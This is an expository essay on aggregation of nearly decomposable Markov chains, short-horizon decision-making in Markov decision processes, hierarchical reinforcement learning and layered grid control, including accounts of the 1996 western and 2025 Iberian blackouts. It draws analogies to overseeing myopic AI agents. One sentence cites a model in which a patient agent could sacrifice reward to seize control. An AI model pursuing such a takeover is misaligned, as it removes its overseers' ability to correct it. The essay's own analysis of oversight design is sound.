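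The 1975 paper also gives a procedure for second-order estimates, which correct for the main effect of traffic between modules on the shares inside them and have an error of order ε². The correction reduces the error by a smaller factor when ε is larger, which is also when the original approximation is worse. If the other factors are near one, the error falls from a thousandth to a millionth when ε is 0.001, but only from a tenth to a hundredth when ε is 0.1.

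Modern solvers get a precise answer by alternating between the aggregate model and the modules. *On Mixed-Precision Iterative Methods and Analysis for Nearly Completely Decomposable Markov Processes*, by Kalantzis, Squillante and Wu, describes a standard method that solves the aggregate model, then solves each module again with arrivals from other modules included, and repeats. In their version, each pass reduces the error by a factor of order ε. They tested it with couplings from 0.01 to 0.2.

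A small ε does not guarantee a good approximation if a module settles slowly inside, as with the thickly partitioned room in the building. Suppose states 4 and 5 exchange a thousand times less often and nothing else changes. The estimated shares inside B stay the same, because they depend only on the ratio of the two exchange rates. But the chain now often leaves B before settling into those shares, so it matters which state it entered through. The exact probability of state 4 becomes 0.179, so the estimate of 0.1585 is 11% too low, although ε is still 0.001.

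Checking how rarely the chain leaves B would not reveal this problem. The 1971 report defines a module's *cohesiveness* as the chance that the chain stays there for another step after it has already been inside for a long time. B's cohesiveness is 0.9993 before the change and 0.9994 after it.

A wrong partition causes even larger errors. If states 3 and 4 are swapped, so that state 4 joins states 1 and 2 while state 3 joins state 5, the method gives state 5 a probability of zero, although the chain spends 12% of its time there. It also gives state 3 almost three times its true probability. Anyone with the full matrix could catch this mistake, because the chain would leave one of the supposed modules with probability 0.9 per step.

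### Error bounds without the exact answer

For a large system, the exact answer is often too expensive to compute. Michel and Siegle (2024), in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, bound the error without it. They compare one step of the aggregate model with one step of the full chain from the same starting point. Let δ be the largest mismatch, E₀ the error at the start and Eₖ the error after k steps, where an error is the sum of the absolute differences over all states. When the reduced model is itself a Markov chain,

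Eₖ ≤ E₀ + kδ.

In the eight-state example, δ is about 0.0004. If the modules have already settled internally at the start, E₀ is zero and the error after 100 steps is at most 0.04. After 5,000 steps the bound exceeds 2, the largest possible error, so it is no longer useful. The actual long-run error is about 0.0003. The bound adds a mismatch at every step and never subtracts the errors that fade as the modules settle again. Michel and Siegle show that the bound is tight in general for a finite number of steps, but not for the long run.

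In the version of the example where B settles slowly, δ is the same but the long-run error is about 0.04, more than a hundred times larger. So a close match over one step doesn't guarantee one in the long run.

Dayar and Stewart instead calculate upper and lower limits on the long-run share of time spent in each module. They find that the chain spends exactly half its time in C, but they can only place the share for A between 16% and 37% and the share for B between 13% and 34%. The limits are wide because the balance between A and B depends on very small probabilities, so a tiny absolute error in them matters a lot. Stewart and Zhang show that even a computer's rounding errors may make a standard way of solving the equations fail on such chains.

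As with the leak in the building, one short-lived worker can't measure the rate of these slow moves. The chain leaves A about once every 1,100 steps, so measuring that rate to within about 10% requires around 100 exits, or about 110,000 steps in A.

Counting exits from A also requires knowing which states belong to A. *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain* (Sonnentag, 2025) avoids choosing modules in advance by letting each variable in the reduced model mix all the original states. When the reduced model is exact, it is also the smallest exact model. But the test for how many variables to keep takes a very long time to run, and a mixture of every state could be hard to interpret or record.

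### When congestion feeds on itself

The long-run probabilities of the slow level show that the shared computer can admit too many programs to main memory. Admitting another program makes it more likely that some program is ready while the others wait for pages. But it also leaves each program less of the 48-page memory, so the pages a program needs are more often absent. With too many programs, the second effect outweighs the first and the machine mostly swaps pages, which engineers call *thrashing*.

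When the congestion is n, the 20 users together send (20 − n)/32 requests per second, because a user waiting for an answer can't send another request. The congestion holds steady when programs finish at the same rate as requests arrive. As n grows, the finishing rate rises, then falls, then levels off if the machine limits the number of programs in memory. The two rates can therefore be equal at three values of n.

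At the lowest of these values, one extra request makes the machine finish programs faster than new ones arrive, so congestion falls back. At the middle value, an extra request slows the machine by more than it slows arrivals. The queue grows, which slows the machine further, until congestion reaches the highest value, where so many users are waiting that few new requests arrive. Courtois called the lowest and highest values stable and the middle one unstable, and conjectured that congestion would swing between the two stable values.

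Watching any single program doesn't reveal this shift in advance. In the model, each program needs the same pages in the same order whatever the congestion. It fetches them more often when it has less memory, but that doesn't show whether congestion is just below the middle value, and likely to fall, or just above it, and likely to rise. A few chance arrivals can push congestion past that value. By the time pages are arriving very slowly, the machine is already thrashing.

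Studying programs one at a time also suggests the wrong remedy, which is to limit the machine to six programs at once. The machine works best with about three, which have 16 pages of memory each. Courtois found that a program by itself gains little from having more than about seven pages in memory, so six programs would each seem to have enough, but the machine as a whole would still be overloaded.

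### A limit on admissions

The remedy is to set a fixed limit on the number of programs in main memory and make the rest wait outside. Courtois calculated the average congestion for 20 terminals under several limits. The other two columns follow from his figures and the users' 32-second pause.

| Most programs in memory | Average congestion | Requests finished per minute | Average response time |
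|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 15 | 48 seconds |
| 2 | 7.49 | 23 | 19 seconds |
| 3 | 5.25 | 28 | 11 seconds |
| 4 | 5.71 | 27 | 13 seconds |
| 10 | 15.7 | 8 | 2 minutes |
| 20 | 19.1 | 1.7 | 11 minutes |

With 20 terminals, a limit of 20 programs at a time has no effect, and the processor does useful work only about 4% of the time. Lowering the limit to three raises this to 64%, and almost everybody waits less, even though programs are let in later.

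With a limit of three programs in memory, the machine never runs more slowly than it does with three in memory and others waiting, however long the queue grows. The limit doesn't completely remove the two stable values, and the congestion is still most often near one or well above three. When other programs are waiting, a program loses its pages at the end of each turn and must fetch them again, which slows the machine somewhat. But the higher value now means a moderate queue instead of a near standstill.

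The programs in this case have short tasks and no information about one another. The scheduler, the part of the operating system that admits them, runs longer than any of them, but it only compares the number of programs in memory with a limit of three. It doesn't need a log of past congestion, a forecast or a long-term goal, because Courtois had already used statistics on many programs to choose the limit. If users began to run larger programs, three might become too many, but the scheduler would still admit three. A periodic reviewer would have to measure the programs again and lower the limit.

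## A workshop with slow wear: what short-horizon decisions cost

Unlike the programs on the shared computer, a machinist decides at every step how to run a machine, and those decisions can change a slow variable. The usual model for decisions like these is the *Markov decision process*, which Avrachenkov, Filar and colleagues (2016) define in *Singularly perturbed linear programs and Markov decision processes*. At each step the system is in some state, and a decision-maker picks one of the actions available in that state. The action earns an immediate reward and sets the probabilities of the next state.

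In this invented example, all the machines in a workshop run off one drive shaft, and a worker can run a machine gently or hard. Each step of hard running earns 1 extra but has a 0.1% chance of damaging the shaft. While the shaft is damaged, the shop loses 20 per step whatever the worker does. The fitters have a 1% chance of finishing the repair at each step, so the damage lasts 100 steps on average.

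As in the eight-state chain, the modules here are groups of states. There are two groups, one for a sound shaft and one for a damaged shaft. Jobs come and go quickly within each group, and the condition of the shaft is the slow variable.

A shop that always runs hard goes about 1,000 steps between breakdowns, and each breakdown costs 2,000 on average, so each hard step earns 1 extra and has an expected cost of 2. The shop earns 1,000 extra before a breakdown, then loses 2,000 over the next 100 steps. Averaged over all 1,100 steps, it earns 0.91 less per step than it would by running gently.

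### How far ahead a worker has to count

Suppose a worker's objective includes only the n steps after the present one, and so omits any part of the repair that falls later. If everyone runs gently afterwards, the objective includes an expected cost of 2(1 − 0.99ⁿ) for each hard step.

| Later steps that count | Expected cost counted | Apparent gain from a hard step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
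| 10 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 40 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 69 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 1.73 | −0.73 |
| no limit | 2.00 | −1.00 |

Running hard looks profitable when fewer than about 69 steps remain. If each worker has a 40-step shift and considers only that shift, they all run hard throughout. Of the workers who start with a sound shaft, 96% also finish with one, and these end up 40 better off than if they had run gently. When the shaft breaks, later shifts bear 83% of the cost on average.

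A longer stay reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A worker who stays for 1,000 steps, and counts only those, runs the workshop gently until about 69 steps remain and then runs it hard. The planner in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* uses a window that moves forward with it, so if that window were 100 steps long, it would always run the workshop gently.

The break-even discount factor γ is about 0.990. In Saklakov's model, an agent that patient could be willing to give up a lot of reward to seize control, although a step there needn't last as long as one in the workshop. Even so, a developer who wants workers to protect the shaft through their own foresight has to restore some of the patience that myopia was meant to remove.

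### Solving the modules first and the links second

Control engineers found another way to account for slow effects. Quadrat and Delebecque studied the control of nearly decomposable chains in *Optimal control of Markov chains admitting strong and weak interactions* (1981), and Phillips and Kokotović published related work the same year. Jiang and Sethi applied the idea to factories in *A State Aggregation Approach to Manufacturing Systems* (1991).

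A survey chapter, *Markov decision processes with weak and strong interaction*, explains the procedure with a production line of two machines. The first machine often breaks down and recovers, while the second rarely does. The manager chooses how much preventive maintenance to do in each state, weighing its cost against lost capacity. The states form two modules, one in which the second machine works and one in which it is down.

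The manager averages over each module as Courtois did, but does so once for every possible maintenance plan. This gives each plan's average cost and the average rate at which the second machine fails or recovers under that plan. In the aggregate problem, an action is a complete plan for a module, and the solution specifies which plan to follow whenever the line is in that module.

The combined policy is near-optimal: its long-run average cost exceeds the best possible by an amount of order ε, so the gap shrinks to zero as the links between modules weaken. The theorem requires a finite set of actions. It also requires that, under every plan, each module on its own can get from any of its states to any other, and that the whole system can too. Because the result concerns the average over unlimited time, it doesn't guarantee a near-optimal cost in any particular month. As with Courtois's error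 estimates, the size of the gap also depends on more than ε.

The procedure doesn't optimize each module as if the others did not exist, because that would fail. Abbad and Filar (1991), in *Aggregation-Disaggregation Algorithm for E2-Singularly Perturbed Limiting Average Markov Control Problems*, explain why with a two-state chain that switches with probability ε/2 at each step. In the long run, the chain spends half its time in each state for any ε above zero, however small, but if ε is exactly zero, it never leaves the state it started in. In the workshop, setting the 0.001 to zero would make hard running seem to cost nothing.

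Abbad and Filar keep the modules' calculations separate but correct the rewards inside them. To each action's reward they add the chance that it leads to another module, multiplied by the value of being in that module. Because that value depends on what later workers do, the algorithm alternates between updating the values and updating the policy.

In the workshop, the algorithm takes two rounds. If everybody runs hard, a sound shaft is worth 1,909 more than a damaged one. The deduction for a hard step is therefore 0.001 × 1,909, or 1.91. This is more than the 1 the step earns, so the workers should switch to gentle running. If everybody runs gently, a sound shaft is worth 2,000 more than a damaged one, and the deduction rises to 2. Gentle running is still the best choice, so the algorithm stops.

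*Modeling of Singularly Perturbed Systems with Application to Markov Chains* (Aldhaheri, 1988) gives a larger example, a power station with two generating units. Demand is for zero, one or two units and changes quickly. At each step there is a 10% chance of losing a working unit. The operator chooses u, the chance per step of repairing a broken unit, from 0.02 to 0.2. The penalty for repair effort is 30u², and the penalty for a shortage is the square of the number of units missing.

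The first two columns of figures below are Aldhaheri's. The third follows from the same model if the operator counts only the current step's cost.

| | Best policy | Aggregate model's policy | One-step operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| u with two units working | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| u with one unit working | 0.105 to 0.112, depending on demand | 0.110 | 0.02 |
| u with none working | 0.127 to 0.150, depending on demand | 0.141 | 0.02 |
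| Average cost per step | 0.671 | 0.672 | 1.063 |

The aggregate model's policy ignores current demand and costs only 0.1% more than the best policy, even though ε is 0.2 here. The one-step operator never spends more than the minimum on repairs, because repair effort adds to cost now, while the unit comes back later. The operator's average cost is 58% above the best possible.

Two values from the aggregate model are enough to correct this. Having two working units instead of one is worth about 6.6, and having one instead of none is worth about 8.4. If the station credits the operator with the corresponding amount for each unit restored, an operator with one unit working minimises 30u² − 6.6u and chooses u = 0.11. With none working, the same calculation gives u = 0.14. These are the aggregate model's choices, even though the operator still looks only one step ahead.

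Very weak links also cause the numerical trouble that Stewart and Zhang described. With ε at 0.001, the standard method applied to all nine states was still fluctuating after 100 rounds, while Aldhaheri's aggregated version settled in five to seven. *Aggregation of the policy iteration method for nearly completely decomposable Markov chains* (Aldhaheri and Khalil, 1991) developed that version further. Ho and Parpas likewise found, in *Singularly perturbed markov decision processes*, that the main benefit of aggregation is a smaller model without this numerical weakness.

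### A charge for hard running

The same remedy works in the shop if the manager charges the worker 2 for every hard step. A worker who looks one step ahead then compares a gain of 1 with a charge of 2 and runs gently. If a rush job earns 3 extra per step, the worker runs hard, which is also right because the shop gains 1 on average. A ban on hard running would have lost that job. The worker doesn't have to remember anything or care about later shifts.

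The charge should cover only the part of the cost that the worker leaves out. A worker who looks 40 steps ahead already counts 0.66 of the full cost of 2, so the right charge is 1.34. A charge of 2 would bring the total to 2.66, and the worker would turn down a job worth 2.5.

Someone has to compute the charge from three figures: the chance of damage per hard step, the loss per step while the shaft is damaged, and the average length of a repair. These can't be estimated from a single shift. After ten breakdowns, which take about 10,000 hard steps or 250 shifts of hard running, the estimated chance of damage is usually within about a third of the true value. That is normally accurate enough to tell that the charge should be above 1.

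A periodic reviewer could compute the charge in a few minutes, using only a log of hard steps, breakdowns and repair times. This task is also short, but the reviewer must do it with the aim of raising the shop's long-run average. In AI training, an overseer's approval of individual actions could serve as such a charge.

Moderate errors in the charge do little harm. On ordinary jobs, any charge above 1 leads to the right choice. A wrong charge changes the decision only for jobs whose extra earnings lie between the charge and the true cost, and the loss per step on such a job is at most the error in the charge.

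An outdated charge can cost the shop more. Suppose a fitter leaves and repairs start to take 300 steps. The true cost of a hard step is now 6, but the charge is still 2, so workers keep accepting rush jobs worth 3 and the shop loses 3 on each hard step. The change shows up slowly in the log, which gains only one new repair time per thousand hard steps.

If a charge becomes too high, there may be no evidence of it. Suppose the shop installs a shaft that is ten times less likely to break. Hard running now costs 0.2 and would be profitable on every job. But while the charge stays at 2, nobody runs hard on ordinary jobs, and if rush jobs are rare, the log stays almost empty. The reviewer could order a trial of 3,000 hard steps. The old shaft would have had only a 5% chance of surviving that many, so a trial without a breakdown would be good evidence that the new shaft is better. If the new shaft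 turns out to be no better, the trial will have cost the shop about 3,000.

The charge also applies only to the action the manager specified. If skipping the oiling saves 1 per step and carries the same risk to the shaft, a one-step worker will skip it, and the manager will need a second charge.

### Treating the shaft like the weather

Each worker in the uncharged shop takes the shaft's condition as given. In *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations*, the philosopher Naftali Weinberger calls this kind of step *exogenization*, a term he takes from Iwasaki and Simon. A variable is *exogenous* in a causal model if nothing else in the model affects it. Exogenization means moving to a shorter time scale, where one treats a very slow variable as a constant and ignores very weak influences. In Weinberger's example, rain affects the wheat harvest over a few years,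 but the harvest doesn't affect the rain. Over a century, farming does influence the climate, so whether rainfall can be taken as given depends on the period.

The simplification barely reduces the accuracy of the machinists' forecasts. A worker who runs hard and predicts that a sound shaft will still be sound at the next step is right 999 times in 1,000. But on an ordinary job, the decision based on this prediction is wrong every time, because it ignores a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 2,000. Error bounds on the probabilities, like those for the shared computer, can't show by themselves whether a model is good enough to act on.

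Weinberger also discusses a bathtub with a running tap. Opening the drain wider makes water leave faster at first. The water level then falls, reducing the pressure at the drain, until the outflow again equals the inflow. A ten-second experiment would correctly show that a wider drain increases the outflow, but that effect is gone after an hour. In the workshop the effect even reverses sign, since hard running adds 1 to a typical step but subtracts 0.91 in the long run.

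Some algorithms freeze slow variables on purpose. The method in *Faster Approximate Dynamic Programming by Freezing Slow States* (Wang and Jiang, 2023) holds the slow part of the state at its current value for a block of T steps and solves this short problem as if nothing came after it. It then chooses one action per block by solving an upper-level problem in which the slow part can move. This resembles a team of short-horizon workers with a reviewer who steps in once every T steps.

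Wang and Jiang trace the loss to three sources: treating the slow state as fixed during a block, ignoring the value of the state at the end of the block, and solving the upper level only approximately. Longer blocks increase the first error, while discounting eventually reduces the second. In tests on queues, maintenance-type problems and electricity demand, the method found good policies with much less computation than standard methods. Policies that left out the slow state altogether did particularly badly. So a worker who reads the thermometer at the start of a shift and then treats the temperature as fixed can do far better than one who never reads it.

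Their guarantee wouldn't protect the workshop, though. It assumes that the slow state moves only a small distance at each step and that nearby states have similar values. The shaft is slow only in that it seldom changes, and when it does, the shop is suddenly 2,000 worse off. With blocks of 40 steps, solving the frozen problem would lead to hard running for 39 of them, and the upper level could correct only the other one. A better upper level wouldn't fix this while the workers below it pay no charge. The method works better for slow variables such as prices and weather, because the decision-maker usually can't change them.

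### The nearest door

Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000) describes the same conflict for tasks that a programmer has divided into subtasks. A policy is *recursively optimal* if each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies of the smaller subtasks inside it. It is *hierarchically optimal* if it earns the most total reward of any policy the division allows. Even a hierarchically optimal policy may be worse than the best possible policy, because the division can rule the best one out.

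A robot in the left room of a maze has to reach a goal in the right room in as few moves as possible. Two doors connect the rooms. The first subtask is to leave the left room, and the second is to reach the goal. From some squares the lower door is nearer, so using it completes the first subtask in the fewest moves. But the goal is 6 moves from the lower door and only 2 from the upper one, so the robot loses more moves in the second room than it saved in the first.

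Dietterich looks for recursively optimal policies anyway, because a program can then solve each subtask independently of where it will be used and reuse the solution elsewhere. Assigning values of −2 and −6 to the exits makes the best local policy also the best overall.

The workshop could do this too, by charging a worker 2,000 for leaving a damaged shaft at the end of a shift. The exit charge covers the expected part of the repair that falls after the shift, so a hard step costs 2 at any point in the shift. This charge doesn't depend on how far ahead the worker counts. But the worker now has to know the 0.001 chance of damage, which the charge per hard step already included.

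Finding the right exit values can take as much work as solving the whole problem. Dietterich describes an earlier method by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses, solves the subtasks, and updates the guesses from the result. It reaches a hierarchically optimal policy, but it doesn't always save time because it has to solve the subtasks repeatedly. In practice, Dietterich gave every desired exit a value of 0 and every other exit a large penalty, such as −100, and this worked well on the problems he tried.

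*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) points to another option within Dietterich's framework, which is to pass the relevant facts to the subtask. A programmer could tell the robot where the goal is and include the choice of door in its instructions. In the workshop, information alone would not be enough. A worker who knows exactly how a broken shaft will affect the next shift still runs the machine hard if its objective covers only its own shift.

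Dietterich also reports that it's easy to define a subtask's goal badly. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the subtask in the right room ends when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room, which is a natural copy of the left room's rule. A door is nearer than the goal from most squares in the right room, so the robot goes back through it, leaves the left room again by the nearest door, and repeats this forever, completing a subtask each time.

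## The power grid: fast local control and slow coordination

When a power grid's frequency drifts, simple local devices react first and a slower controller corrects the error they leave, so keeping the frequency steady doesn't depend on anyone's foresight. In the workshop, the manager's charge similarly let workers who looked only one step ahead protect the shaft. Investigators have also determined what operators in each region could see before two large blackouts.

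### Regions that swing against each other

Generators on an alternating-current grid all turn in step, at 60 cycles per second (hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. The lines between them behave rather like springs. If one generator's rotor gets slightly ahead of another's, more power flows from the first to the second, which slows the first and speeds up the second. Because the rotors are heavy, they overshoot and swing back and forth around their common speed until the motion dies out.

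Strong links between plants in the same region act like stiff springs, while the long lines between regions act like soft ones. A region's generators therefore move almost as one mass in the grid's slowest swings. Around 1980, the control engineers Petar Kokotović, Joe Chow and colleagues developed this idea as *slow coherency*. They grouped generators that move together in the slowest swings and treated each group as a module in an aggregate model.

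Trudnowski (2026), in *Thirty Years after 1996*, gives an example with four generators. In the slowest swing, which repeats about every two seconds, generators 1 and 2 speed up while 3 and 4 slow down. The swings inside each pair are a little over twice as fast. The gap is modest partly because the frequency of a swing is proportional to the square root of the coupling, while the rate at which heat evens out is proportional to the coupling itself. If two pairs of generators were coupled in the same proportions as the two rooms in the building, they would swing against each other about 14 times more slowly than the generators inside each pair, compared with 200 times for heat.

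The grid of western North America has both fast local swings and slower swings between regions. *Review of Recent Reliability Issues and System Events* (Hauer and Dagle, 1999) reports simulations in which engineers varied the power at either end of a direct-current line from Oregon to Los Angeles. Changes at the Los Angeles end had no effect on a swing of about 1 hertz at the Grand Coulee dam in Washington State. They affected the 0.33-hertz swing between Canada and California twice as much as changes at the Oregon end did.

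Trudnowski lists the swings between regions that engineers now recognise:

| Frequency | What swings against what |
|---|---|
| 0.20–0.30 Hz | Alberta against the rest of the grid |
| 0.35–0.45 Hz | Alberta, the Northwest and the South, each against its neighbour |
| 0.35–0.45 Hz | Colorado and eastern Wyoming against the rest |
| 0.50–0.72 Hz | British Columbia, the northern US and the southern US, each against its neighbour |
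| 0.70–0.90 Hz | Montana against the rest |

The slowest swing disappears when Alberta disconnects, so the list of swings depends on which lines are in service. Engineers didn't know about the Colorado swing in 1996.

### Testing one area at a time

Perhaps no one knows every detail of a grid that spans many companies and crosses borders. But applying the local version of the theorem by Yu and colleagues requires knowing only the links inside one group and the links leading out of it.

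A group's *severability* is defined using a walker who moves at random along the links. *Retention* is the probability that a walker who starts in the group hasn't left by time t. *Mixing* measures how little the position of a walker who has stayed depends on the starting point. Both run from 0 to 1, and severability at time t is their average. It is low at first because the walker is still near the start, and it falls later because the walker has probably left. For room A in the insulated building, it peaks at about 0.99 after a little over two and a half hours.

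The theorem allows two approximations. One can ignore how a disturbance that reaches the group affects the rest of the system until some time T. One can also replace the group with a single variable that, at each step, keeps a fixed fraction of its value, passes out the rest in fixed proportions and gains whatever flows in. Both errors are of the order of one minus the severability at T, so the best T is when severability peaks. Groups may peak at different times, but if all have high severability at some common time, the original theorem follows.

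Yu and colleagues tried this method on a standard test grid, made of three identical 24-node grids joined by a few lines and one extra node. It found the three areas, with severabilities of 0.75 to 0.81. They then simulated the full nonlinear grid with every node, and again with a whole area merged into one variable. The merger had little effect on the other nodes. When they instead merged an arbitrary connected group whose severability was about 0.65 or less, the simulation differed greatly from the original.

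The test was fairly easy for the method because nodes within a group started at the same angle, so merging them into one variable lost little internal motion. The severability scores come from a simplified model that omits the rotors' inertia, so disturbances fade instead of oscillating. Even so, they correctly predicted which merger would work in the fuller model.

### Frequency control in layers

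Suppose a plant producing 1,000 megawatts (MW) fails. The remaining generators supply less power than customers use, so their rotors slow down. Each plant's *governor*, a device that responds to the rotor's speed, opens the turbine's valve wider as the speed falls. The governors stop the decline within seconds. They need no record of past speeds, and they need no information from other plants because the frequency is nearly the same everywhere on the grid.

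But a governor adds power only while the frequency is low, in proportion to the drop. If the grid's *stiffness* is 10,000 MW per hertz, the governors supply the missing 1,000 MW only once the frequency has fallen by 0.1 hertz. A 60-hertz grid would stay at 59.9 hertz until something else corrected it.

A slower controller removes this offset by *integral action*, which means adding up the error over time and ordering power in proportion to the total. Suppose it orders 5,000 MW per hertz-minute of accumulated error. If the frequency is 0.1 hertz low, the order at first grows by 500 MW a minute. As that power arrives, the frequency recovers and the governors withdraw the power they had added.

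| Minutes after the governors settle | Governors supply | Slow controller supplies | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 MW | 0 MW | 59.900 Hz |
| 2 | 368 MW | 632 MW | 59.963 Hz |
| 5 | 82 MW | 918 MW | 59.992 Hz |
| 10 | 7 MW | 993 MW | 59.999 Hz |

By the end the error is practically zero, but the accumulated total is 0.2 hertz-minutes, so the controller keeps its command at 1,000 MW. The controller stores only this total. It doesn't forecast or compare alternatives, so it is far simpler than a persistent agent. A replacement computer that copied the total could take over without disturbing the frequency. If the replacement started from zero, it would withdraw the 1,000 MW, and the frequency would drop to 59.9 hertz again while the total built back up.

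Large grids have a separate slow controller for each area, and these controllers must determine which area makes up a loss. Each calculates an *area control error*, which combines the frequency error with any deviation from the scheduled power exchange with neighbouring areas. Suppose areas A and B each provide half the stiffness and the failed plant is in A. Governors in B supply 500 MW, which flows to A. B's exports are then 500 MW above schedule, but its governors should add exactly that much at that frequency, so its area control error is zero. A is importing 500 MW more than scheduled while its own governors supply another 500 MW, so its error is the full 1,000 MW. Only A's slow controller therefore raises output, although neither controller receives any information about where the failure happened.

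Over the next minutes to hours, dispatchers and scheduling programs move the 1,000 MW to plants that can keep supplying it cheaply, which frees the fast reserves for another failure. Dispatch involves forecasts, and dispatchers also have to know how much power each line can carry, which the running total doesn't include.

### The western outage of 10 August 1996

On a hot day in August 1996, a power oscillation between the north and south of the western grid grew until the grid broke into four islands. About 7.5 million customers lost power, some for nine hours, according to the official investigation, reprinted in the House Committee on Resources' *Bonneville/Western U.S. Power Outage* (1997).

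The grid had been growing more vulnerable for years. In the 1980s, plant owners replaced the slow devices that regulate a generator's voltage with fast electronic ones, which help the generator stay in step after a fault. Trudnowski explains that this change also reduced the damping of swings. New connections to Canada and heavier flows further weakened the damping between north and south. Engineers added *power system stabilizers*, which adjust a generator's voltage control to oppose swings, but these work badly on swings they aren't tuned for. This is close to what the hypothesis about short-horizon workers predicts, since each plant's improvement passed its own tests while a problem grew between regions.

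A log might not have revealed the decline, because damping depended heavily on the day's flows and on which lines were in service. In Hauer and Dagle's figures, damping of the north–south swing was 7.5% in December 1992, 4.5% the following March and 10.6% in July 1995. The western utilities considered damping below 4% dangerous. At 4%, each swing is about a fifth smaller than the last. The first three columns below are Hauer and Dagle's, and the last is calculated from the damping.

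| Time on 10 August | Event | Damping | Each swing compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:52 | Operators' braking resistor switches on | 8.4% | 41% smaller |
| 14:52 | A line near Portland trips | 3.7% | 21% smaller |
| 15:42 | A heavily loaded line near Portland trips | 3.5% | 20% smaller |
| 15:47:40 | Growing oscillation begins | −3.1% | 22% larger |
| 15:48:50 | Grid is about to separate | −6.3% | 49% larger |

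A reviewer who measured the damping once that day, at 10:52, would have found a healthy grid.

In the hour and a half before the blackout, three lightly loaded lines near Portland went out of service, two of them after touching trees. Dispatchers at the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that ran the lines, judged none of them crucial on its own. Together the losses weakened the grid, but Bonneville did not widely notify other utilities. Then a line carrying 1,300 MW sagged into a tree, and its power took a longer route east of the Cascade Mountains. Voltages fell, and the McNary dam ran at its limit to support them. Five minutes later another line touched a tree, and faulty protective equipment began to disconnect McNary's 13 generators one by one. The swing grew for about 70 seconds, until the lines between Oregon and California tripped.

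The slow frequency controller made matters worse. When the loss of McNary lowered the frequency, governors and area controllers raised output, mostly at dams on the upper Columbia River. That was the right response to the errors they measured, but it sent more power over the same overstressed lines. Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999), in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, found that damping fell from about zero to −2.7% as this extra power arrived. They also blame the direct-current line's controls for the oscillation's later growth, though Hauer and Dagle regard that as unsettled.

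Each swing took about four seconds, which is slow only compared with the swings inside a region. A dispatcher's eight-hour shift covers about 7,000 of these four-second swings. Watching for longer would not have helped a dispatcher who could not see the other regions. Hauer and Dagle think some utilities might have changed their output if they had known how many lines were out near Portland. Measurements from a single place could not show which regions were swinging against which. That takes sensors in several regions with synchronised clocks, and Trudnowski notes that the grid had no such network in 1996.

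However, the weakening damping was detectable from the power flow on one line between Oregon and California, which a Bonneville control centre was recording. Hauer and Dagle estimate that better software could have given operators about six minutes' warning. Prototypes of such software existed, but nobody had installed them.

The planners got no warning from their model either. Kosterev and colleagues simulated the day's events with the standard model, which the utilities had built from data each supplied on its own equipment, and the swings died away. To match the recordings, they had to add the area controllers, represent the direct-current line in detail, and change how power plants and customers' motors responded. Hauer and Dagle report that another team matched the recordings with different changes, so a good match doesn't prove that every change was right.

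Records and long-lived institutions both existed, but a persistent record is of little use if nobody has the time or competence to act on it. Hauer and Dagle write that technical groups had already reported all the problems, with remedies, to the regional reliability council. But the member utilities had cut planning staff, and the council had "lost its collective memory" of the reports. Hauer had worked on the earlier studies, which may have influenced this judgement. Still, the investigators separately found that a similar line failure on 13 July should have served as a warning.

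The investigation led to more than 90 recommendations. Bonneville trimmed more trees and agreed with Californian utilities on a list of facilities whose failure it would always report, so that dispatchers no longer had to judge which ones mattered. Dispatchers adopted a rule of cutting power transfers before looking for the cause. Four regional coordinators were to watch the whole western grid in real time. The utilities also restored a scheme, out of service that day, for deliberately splitting the grid in an emergency. It would have cut the weak links, stopping the swing and leaving islands better able to supply themselves.

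Synchronised sensors are now common, and for more than two decades Bonneville has regularly disturbed the grid on purpose to measure its damping. These tests take seconds and serve as periodic checks. Automatic control across regions has been harder. In 1978 engineers began to damp the north–south swing by varying power on the direct-current line, but the controller, which used only local measurements, destabilised another swing, and they eventually turned it off. From 2010 to 2018 they tested a version that used wide-area measurements, but it is not in use today. Trudnowski thinks that local stabilisers at key plants might have prevented the 1996 instability if engineers had tuned them to the swings between regions. In that case, engineers would have needed information about the whole grid only when choosing the settings.

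### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The blackout of continental Spain and Portugal fits the pattern much less well. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published the final report of a 49-member expert panel in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* explains that the panel blamed a combination of factors and that the failure spread through excessive voltage.

Two oscillations did precede it. The first, at 0.63 hertz, ran from 12:03 to 12:08 and mainly affected Spain and Portugal. EPRG (2026), a presentation from an energy research group at Cambridge, attributes it to faulty controls at a single solar plant. The second, at 0.21 hertz, ran from 12:19 to 12:22 and was part of a known swing between the east, centre and west of the continental grid. According to Modern Power Systems, control rooms responded by cutting Spain's exports to France, connecting more lines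 in southern Spain and changing how the direct-current link to France operated. Both oscillations died down. The French and Spanish operators had a joint protocol for such events, so ordinary shift staff could handle a cross-border effect without having to devise a plan.

These steps also raised the voltage. Lightly loaded lines produce more *reactive power*, which moves back and forth in an alternating-current circuit without doing useful work. A surplus pushes voltage up, but generators and devices called shunt reactors can absorb it. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of slides on the findings, describes several weaknesses in Spain's voltage control. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Some conventional plants absorbed less than the rules required. Operators switched the reactors by hand and had disconnected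 some while the voltage was low during the oscillations. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

At 12:32:57, 355 MW of generation disconnected near Granada. Those plants stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and tripped other plants. Another 727 MW disconnected at 12:33:16 and 928 MW a second later. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Automatic systems cut off customers to restore the balance between supply and demand, but that couldn't correct the excess voltage, because voltage tends to rise when lines carry less power.

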